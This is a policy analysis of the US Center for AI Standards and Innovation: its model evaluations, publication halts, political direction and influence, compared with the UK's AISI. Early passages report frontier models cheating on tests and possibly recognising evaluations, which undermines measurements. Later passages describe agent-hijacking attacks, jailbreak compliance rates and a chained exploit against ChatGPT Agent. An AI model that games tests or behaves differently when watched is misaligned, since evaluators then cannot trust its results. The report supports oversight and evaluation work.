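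METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, met this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that none of its measurements of the model's ability was robust, Forkast reported. Cheating may be getting rarer in the newest models. The security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of its tests, against more than 10 per cent for several other developers' models, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A low rate is less reassuring if the models detect that they are being checked.

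METR had broader doubts about how anyone measures these risks. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out such aims, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

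METR is private, so this uncertainty cannot come from government pay scales or a minister's instructions. But its access was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The company supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Better access may therefore remove some of the doubt, although the two reviews covered different risks.

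### Comparing CAISI with AISI

Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This looks like evidence that CAISI tests models less well than AISI does.

OpenAI's documents only partly support this. The contents page of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists three sections on AISI's work, covering the model's behaviour, how easily people can monitor it, and its safeguards, but none on CAISI's. However, that page omits the lowest level of headings, and the GPT-5.5 card described CAISI's tests at that level three months earlier. In the card for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it had shown the models' capabilities to "the U.S. government", without naming CAISI.

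The GPT-5.5 card allows a closer comparison because OpenAI gave both bodies the launch version and a version that refused fewer hacking requests. Differences in access therefore cannot explain much of the difference in what OpenAI printed from each body. CAISI's cyber results take up one short paragraph, with no scores. They show that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two sets of tasks and that experts saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

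AISI's results are much more detailed. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent (±12.9 points) of AISI's expert-level tasks within five attempts, compared with 71.4 per cent (±19.8 points) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts and failed on a simulated industrial system. Scores kept rising as AISI let the model process more text, up to the limits it had set.

AISI's section is more useful to a reader, but it does not show that CAISI missed anything. Both bodies found a model somewhat better at hacking than its predecessors. OpenAI decides what its system cards contain, and CAISI may have sent it numbers that neither wanted to publish. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and it examined GPT-5.5's biological abilities, the details of which are especially sensitive.

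Counting vulnerabilities also favours a body that looks for them. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards as well as its hacking ability, whereas the card lists only tests of ability by CAISI. However good the staff are, a test of how well a model hacks produces a score rather than a list of flaws in the developer's product.

In 2025, CAISI staff discovered two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. They first thought that attackers could not use the vulnerabilities, but then found a way to combine them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This is strong evidence that CAISI had the skill for such work in 2025. It may have lost some of that skill since, but the later system cards are weak evidence of that.

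CAISI says in its reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which is a better clue to a weakness in CAISI itself. It attributes the gap to differences in prompts, software and limits on text. If more skilled testers routinely got more out of the same models, CAISI would be underestimating what an attacker could do. But it also kept its limits the same for every model to compare them fairly, which does not require the highest possible scores. Rerunning some tests with other evaluators' settings would show how much of the gap comes from that choice.

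If they had tested Kimi K3 separately before combining their results, the tests could have provided a direct comparison of the two bodies. Because they published a single assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether either would have missed something alone.

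## Wording and publishing the findings

Accurate measurements can still leave the public with a misleading picture. Someone has to summarise the results, and officials may then delay the report or never release it. These decisions take judgement, so politicians can influence what the public learns without changing the scores.

A summary can change a report's message simply by leaving out results. When CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the model refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking questions but none of ten longer tasks that required it to build an attack on a browser component. The main text of CAISI's report covers both results, but the summary includes only the second. The omission is defensible, because a real attacker is unlikely to announce a criminal purpose, but it makes the model look more compliant than the full results do.

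### The DeepSeek report of 2025

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, published on 30 September 2025, covered DeepSeek. Politicians had openly chosen the subject. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to study leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. On 1 August, the Office of Senator Young (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to look for backdoors (hidden ways in) in models such as DeepSeek's R1. Both are examples of political direction, because they specified what to study but not what to conclude.

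NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. One American model matched V3.1's performance at 35 per cent lower cost.

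The largest differences were in security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

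Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluators, however, described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

Some of the criticism concerned the measurements, especially of cost. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the 35 per cent figure came from only one American model, GPT-5 mini, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. Crypto News Navigator objected that CAISI had compared the prices companies charge for online use, although anyone can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers. It also said that CAISI had left out newer DeepSeek models that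 cost less than half as much.

The first objection matters to a firm that already owns suitable computers, although running a large model on them is not free. The second is weak because DeepSeek had released the newer models only in the few weeks before the report. In any case, CAISI did not always find American models cheaper. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

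Other criticisms concern the framing. Lutnick's phrase "trailing far behind" fairly describes the cyber results but not all the others. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 40 per cent on one hacking benchmark, against 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. On a test of general knowledge the two scored almost the same, at 89.0 and 89.8 per cent, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics benchmarks. Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" went further beyond the evidence, because the only foreign models in the evaluation were DeepSeek's.

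CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that such narratives appeared in 5 per cent of DeepSeek's answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. Both the ratio and the rates are accurate, but the ratio sounds more alarming.

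The software developer Eric Hartford made a different complaint in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, pointing out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. This does not contradict CAISI, whose security findings concerned how easily outsiders could manipulate the models. But a reader who sees "national security" in an announcement about a Chinese product may well think of spying, which Young had also asked about in the letter.

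None of these critics shows that Lutnick changed a score or a conclusion. He exaggerated the findings in public, but anyone could compare his words with the results printed below them. This was therefore poor communication by an office-holder rather than political interference.

CAISI's next four announcements about Chinese models had no statement from Lutnick and included results favorable to the Chinese developers. Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried on it. Officials dictating conclusions would probably have removed these results.

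### The delayed results on DeepSeek-R1

In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department says CAISI could have told the public about DeepSeek months earlier. The former official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders were "indecisive". CAISI's first public report on R1 came about eight months after the release.

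If this account is right, the testers did not cause the delay. There is also no obvious political reason for hiding the results, since Lutnick was delighted with the report when it came out. The early results may have been more flattering to DeepSeek, but no evidence of that has emerged. The delay began just as a new administration was taking office, and the institute did not get its new name and mission until June. The simplest explanation is that nobody with the authority to publish made a decision, which can happen even when a body has capable staff and no political enemies.

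However, this is one person's recollection, from outside the department that held the results, in an article arguing for more tests of Chinese models. The article's claim that every new Chinese model agrees more closely with the Communist Party also goes beyond CAISI's published evidence. In its December report, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and much less censored in other languages. A dated record of when the staff submitted the R1 results, and whose approval they needed, would be better evidence about the delay than a recollection.

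### The removed web page and the June instruction

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Six days later the page was gone, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story published by CNA. The link led first to an error message and then to CAISI's website, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to questions.

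According to anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in June, White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI security (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted in Hindustan Times). After President Trump signed the order on 2 June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

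The sources gave different motives for the instruction. It fitted a wider push for security agencies to have more say over AI models. But some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted to control model evaluation themselves, and some were upset that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was "working closely together", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

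The instruction was political direction if Cairncross wanted time to decide which findings were too dangerous to publish, but it was interference if he wanted to weaken a rival office, because that reason had nothing to do with the evidence about any model. He may have had both motives.

Two members of Congress protested. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public results help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

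Seven weeks later, in the letter that also raised the directors' departures, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the web page and the block on publication (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models, and asked whether it would test future models for propaganda.

Both letters cite the Journal's article as evidence of the June instruction, so they do not independently confirm it. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, according to ABC News.

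Khanna was right that the censorship results had disappeared, but the June instruction cannot explain why, because CAISI had already left them out of its 1 May report on DeepSeek V4. The AI Action Plan specifically called for such results, so CAISI departed from a written task by omitting them, although the words "as appropriate" leave it some discretion. CAISI may have lacked staff time, decided that other tests were more urgent, or received an unreported instruction.

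### What CAISI published before and after June

The Journal described a halt, but CAISI published two assessments the following month. The table lists CAISI's published assessments of particular models, including two from its time as the US AI Safety Institute. The last column shows whether each assessment included results on Chinese censorship.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Time since release | Censorship results |
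|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with AISI | United States | Tested before release | No |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI o1, with AISI | United States | Tested before release | No |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | About eight months for R1 | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 36 days | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | At most 30 days | No |
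| *June 2026* | *Reported instruction to stop publishing* | | | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | 31 days | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with AISI | China | 7 days | No |

Every assessment published since 2024 has been of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. This pattern began well before June 2026, so the reported instruction did not cause it. CAISI was testing American models throughout, but by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only five reports. Most of its work was already unpublished, except for what developers chose to include in their own safety documents.

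The two July reports fit several accounts of the instruction. It may have covered only American models, which CAISI was not publishing reports on anyway. Officials may have withdrawn it, perhaps after Budd's letter, dated three weeks before the GLM-5.2 report came out. They may also have approved each Chinese report individually. CAISI completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later (CAISI, 2026).

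The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it during those nine days. That edit is harmless and suggests only that staff were keeping the document up to date. But outsiders cannot tell whether anyone made other changes, because CAISI did not publish the earlier draft.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That description fits its model assessments since July better than its work as a whole. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of either. The gap was not unusually long, however. The Associated Press report came 108 days after the Kimi K3 assessment, while 140 days had separated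 the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4.

Other work continued to appear. On 24 November CAISI asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

A month earlier, Scale AI had published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. Scale itself tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Research connected with CAISI can therefore still reach the public through a private partner, but the partner chooses which results to release.

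### Why a one-sided record may be innocent

CAISI has several ordinary reasons to publish more about Chinese models than American ones. The AI Action Plan calls for this, and CAISI could download most of the Chinese models in its reports without the developer's permission. (Kimi K3 was an exception, since CAISI and AISI tested it before Moonshot released it for download.) A report on an unreleased American model could reveal commercial secrets and make the company less willing to supply its next model.

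Chinese developers publish little about safety themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 per cent. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that the companies could have run unpublished tests, and that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American firms. Still, a government report on a Chinese model is more likely to give the public new information than one on an American model that already has a long system card.

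AISI's record was one-sided in the opposite direction. Until 2026 it had published findings only about American systems, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a full assessment, according to Just Security. Nobody has suggested that British ministers were protecting Chinese companies. AISI had concentrated on the most capable models, nearly all of them American, and on developers that gave it early access. Critics should likewise be cautious about inferring a motive from the countries on CAISI's list.

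To find interference, a critic would need to know what CAISI left out. If it had completed reports on ten American models, withholding only the three that found serious flaws would be much stronger evidence of interference than withholding all ten. The public has no list of completed reports, so nobody outside the government can make this comparison.

### The security case for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the problem, and a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Even a bare score can show a criminal which free model is worth using. When AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, the warning reached network defenders and potential attackers at the same time, and Moonshot was due to release the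 model for download within four days.

Publishing the tests can also ruin them, because they may leak into training data. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. In national security work, a detailed report on the information a model can provide about biological weapons could confirm which methods work, and a series of harmless-looking reports could together reveal which dangers the government can detect.

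Officials also have reason to be cautious because developers provide access to their models voluntarily. A body that embarrassed developers by publishing too much might receive fewer models and learn less. A published report can't be taken back, so a short pause while officials work out the rules is reasonable. The June order directed the NSA and other agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. It would have been careless to let CAISI publish similar results before anyone knew what the new process would protect.

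This is a strong case for withholding details and for a temporary halt, but a weaker one for withholding every conclusion. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but it didn't publish the questions. That November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the main findings and recommendations of a report on Chinese AI models and put other material in a classified annex. CAISI could also publish its conclusions about American models while withholding the details, provided the developers agreed or had already released the models.

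Security also explains some of the government's actions better than others. The announcement that officials removed in May contained no test results, and anyone could have copied it during the days it was online. In July, CAISI published assessments of the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, one already free to download and the other about to be. A strict security rule might have held these reports back first, although they probably revealed less to foreign governments, which could test the models themselves, than a report on an unreleased American model would have.

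### Telling secrecy from suppression

An inspector with a security clearance could find out which reports a body had withheld and why. Suppose the body has finished 40 reports, and 20 of them contain details that would help an attacker. If it withheld 16 of those 20 and only 2 of the other 20, security would be a good explanation for the withholding.

Suppose instead that, of the 20 reports without dangerous details, it withheld 7 of the 10 that embarrassed a company with friends in government and only 1 of the 10 that did not. Security concerns could not explain the difference, but the inspector would still have to check for other reasons, such as a promise of confidentiality to that company.

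The terms of the order would also help show whether it was meant to protect security or suppress the finding. A genuine security order would probably name the kinds of information it covered, let staff propose a redacted version, and have an end date or a review date. It would also let staff tell the developer about a flaw. An order to withhold a finding from the developer as well as the public would be much harder to justify on security grounds, because keeping the developer ignorant protects nobody. If staff had offered to remove the dangerous details and officials had still refused to publish, that would be almost conclusive evidence of suppression.

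Staff who suspect suppression may now find it harder to object. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, reported that the Commerce Department, which contains both CAISI and the Census Bureau, had removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The change followed a Census Bureau report linked to a Trump-aligned think tank, so it is not evidence that anyone altered CAISI's findings. But a CAISI scientist whose report is withheld or withdrawn can no longer cite the ban when asking why.

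## Whether governments act on the findings

A finding that officials keep secret can still prevent harm if it reaches someone who can act on it. But according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. In June 2026 the American government held back frontier models made by two companies. CAISI tested models from both, but it is unclear how much its results affected either decision.

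### How a finding leads to a decision

An evaluator without legal powers has to persuade someone else to act on its findings. A developer will often fix a flaw before release for its own reasons. But delaying or withdrawing a model costs the developer money, so a finding that calls for either usually has to reach an official who can apply pressure. Publishing the finding can also put pressure on the developer, since customers may avoid a model after reading a bad report, though CAISI has not published an assessment of an American model since 2024.

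One way to measure an evaluator's influence is to compare how often officials restrict the models it reports as dangerous with how often they restrict the models it clears. If they restrict 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the gap suggests that the findings matter, although officials may have learned of the dangers elsewhere. If they restrict half of each group, the findings make no difference, even if officials quote them in every order.

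Outsiders cannot do this calculation for CAISI because its findings on American models are unpublished. They can only reconstruct individual decisions.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, after postponing it in May. Earlier drafts asked developers to give the government access to their models 90 days before release, and the final version reduced this to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be.

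The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave 60 days to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to create a classified method of measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, about the work in general, but the order does not list Commerce among those the NSA's director must consult about that decision, and it does not mention CAISI.

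The classified method covers only cyber abilities, so if CAISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the order would not require anyone to consider the finding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies on existing budgets, and the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

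A government that wanted classified cyber tests within two months had good reason to prefer the NSA to CAISI, which had about 30 employees. CAISI's limited capacity may therefore be one reason it lacks influence.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. This is weaker than a ban on licences because another clause preserves departments' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

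### Anthropic's models and the export controls

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence. The letter required Anthropic to get one before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had never used export controls this way, and it was unclear whether the law allowed it to dictate who uses an AI system, as Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explained. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

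Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Officials later spoke of a narrow jailbreak. Banning foreign users is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. Commerce may have chosen a ban because it had power over exports but no general power to stop a release.

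Accounts differ on who made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls. At a House hearing in July, a Democrat asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When the committee asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

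Transformer describes a much smaller role for CAISI. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

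Both accounts could be true. Kessler implied CAISI had assessed the risks but did not say it had recommended the letter. Officials may have accepted CAISI's measurements and then argued about what to do. Kessler had an interest in making the decision sound technical, while Transformer relied partly on anonymous sources and other outlets' reporting. A CAISI assessment dated before 12 June would show whether the letter was consistent with the evidence.

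It is also unclear why the controls ended. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Lutnick instead cited an evaluation by Kessler's bureau of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that goods reach people who should not have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The bureau may have assessed who could obtain the models while CAISI assessed their capabilities, but neither evaluation is public.

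Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary process. That threat may help CAISI when it asks for a model, but Commerce can carry out the threat without consulting CAISI.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 25 June Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The offices were the Office of the National Cyber Director, then led by Sean Cairncross, and Michael Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

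The next day OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies. It complied with the request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

CAISI's role is clearer here than in the Anthropic case. It ran further tests before OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, and the company's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted".

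The order of events suggests that CAISI's results affected the release, but the timing also fits a date OpenAI had already planned. In a memo reported on 25 June, Altman told employees he hoped to release the model widely a "couple of weeks later", and the company did so two weeks after that report. If CAISI had found a serious problem and OpenAI had postponed the release, the centre's influence would be easier to see.

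### The clearing house and the unpublished framework

In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reports of software flaws. The announcement names the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as participants but mentions neither Commerce nor CAISI. NDTV, which wrongly listed Commerce as a participant, cited CAISI's absence as a sign that the administration had sidelined it.

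That absence is weak evidence. The June order had already assigned the clearing house to the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA. The clearing house is meant to help organisations find and repair flaws in their software before attackers exploit them, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, whereas CAISI mainly tests AI models.

The voluntary testing framework matters more to CAISI. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said it had finished the framework by the early August deadline but would not reveal its contents. The June order classifies the method of measuring cyber abilities and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates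 asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News (2026).

People who attended or heard about the government's meetings with companies described parts of its review of AI models to Axios. The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several offices share the review, so there may be no single official who has to explain why the government did not act on a warning.

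If this description is right, the framework applies to closed American models, on which CAISI publishes no assessments, and not to the open Chinese models in CAISI's recent public reports. The public therefore cannot check whether the framework leads officials to act on CAISI's warnings about closed American models.

### An accord with auditors that companies hire

Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

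On 3 December administration officials met representatives of the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. Each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These committees will answer to the companies rather than to the government.

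An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. CAISI could guard against this by repeating some of the auditors' tests, but the published descriptions of the accord do not give it that task. The Associated Press reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing would still have if companies relied on internal and hired evaluators.

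Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It reports directly to him and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of them comes from Commerce. CAISI could send its findings to the force, but neither the announcement nor the accord requires anyone to ask for them.

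### Closer ties to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It also reported that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That would have been around April, when the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director. The informal reporting lines that the Associated Press described in November may be part of the same arrangement.

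The account of the invitation came from a Commerce official, who might prefer to describe a loss of control as an invitation. If the account is accurate, though, the cabinet secretary with lawful authority over CAISI chose to share that authority.

Closer ties to the White House could increase CAISI's influence. Its staff seem to have been absent when officials first discussed Mythos, and a place there might get their results to the people making the decision. It might also help them win a larger budget. But the offices that would supervise them had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so a tester who concluded that a restriction was unnecessary or too weak would have to contradict a boss who had already taken a position.

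Decisions would match CAISI's findings more often if it gained influence, because officials would follow the findings, but also if it lost independence, because staff would write what officials wanted. Comparing findings with decisions therefore would not show which effect was stronger. Dated drafts could show whether staff reached their conclusions before officials stated a preference.

AISI's results could provide another check. Suppose CAISI and AISI each flag four in ten of the models they both test. If CAISI's rate fell to one in ten after its officials moved, while AISI's stayed the same, political pressure would be a plausible explanation, as long as neither body's tests or access had changed.

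| What to watch | Sign of more influence | Sign of less independence |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on models that AISI also tests | CAISI and AISI agree about as often as before | CAISI becomes more lenient than AISI on models that officials want released |
| Timing | Officials change their plans after a warning | Staff change a warning after officials announce their plans |
| Staff | Hiring resumes and experienced testers stay | Testers leave and say that managers overruled their findings |
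| Publication | Reports include results that embarrass the administration | Only convenient results appear |

The table omits a larger budget because it would not distinguish between the two, since the White House could also fund a centre generously for producing the findings it wanted. By early November, CAISI had no permanent director and no more than its usual $10 million a year, so the closer ties had brought no visible benefit. There was also no public evidence that officials had altered a finding.

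In November, the White House fired Cairncross, one of CAISI's two reported supervisors, after a series of outages and chose the Pentagon's chief information officer to replace him, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*. The reported reason was unrelated to CAISI, but the firing exposes a weakness of informal arrangements, since no public rule determines whether his successor will also supervise the centre. His departure may also help show the reason for the June instruction to stop publishing model assessments, which he had reportedly helped to give. If CAISI resumes publication under his successor with no other change in policy, that would make it more likely that the halt was Cairncross's own preference.

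### AISI's influence in Britain

AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but according to Transformer, it appears to have more influence across its government than CAISI. It contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber attacks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

AISI is therefore at least as close to the head of government as CAISI would be under the reported plan, yet Transformer treats this as a strength. This suggests that closeness alone should not worry CAISI's critics. AISI has its own chair, a much larger budget and a record of publishing results on the most capable American models. These advantages make it better able to withstand pressure than CAISI, which has a part-time acting director and whose assessments have reportedly been halted.

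However, there is little evidence of AISI's influence. Transformer does not identify a British decision that changed because of an AISI finding. British ministers may also have fewer such decisions to make, because even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Despite its standing in London, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Interference, direction or missing authority

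Most of the decisions since June determined who would act on CAISI's conclusions and under what rules. They did not change its staff, tests, conclusions or publications, so they were not political interference with CAISI.

| Episode | Best judgement | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The June order's choice of the NSA | Political direction | A record that officials wanted to avoid CAISI's conclusions |
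| Export controls on Anthropic | Missing authority at CAISI | A request for CAISI to adjust its assessment to support the letter |
| The delay to GPT-5.6 | Missing authority at CAISI | An instruction to CAISI to clear the model or find fault with it |
| Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force | Political direction | A record that officials excluded CAISI because of its findings |
| The unpublished framework | Political direction | Secret terms that let officials change CAISI's findings |
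| The September accord | Political direction, with a risk of industry capture | A promise to the companies that CAISI would not test them |
| Reporting to the White House | Undecided | Altered findings, or written rules that protect them |
| The firing of Cairncross | Political direction | A link to his supervision of CAISI |

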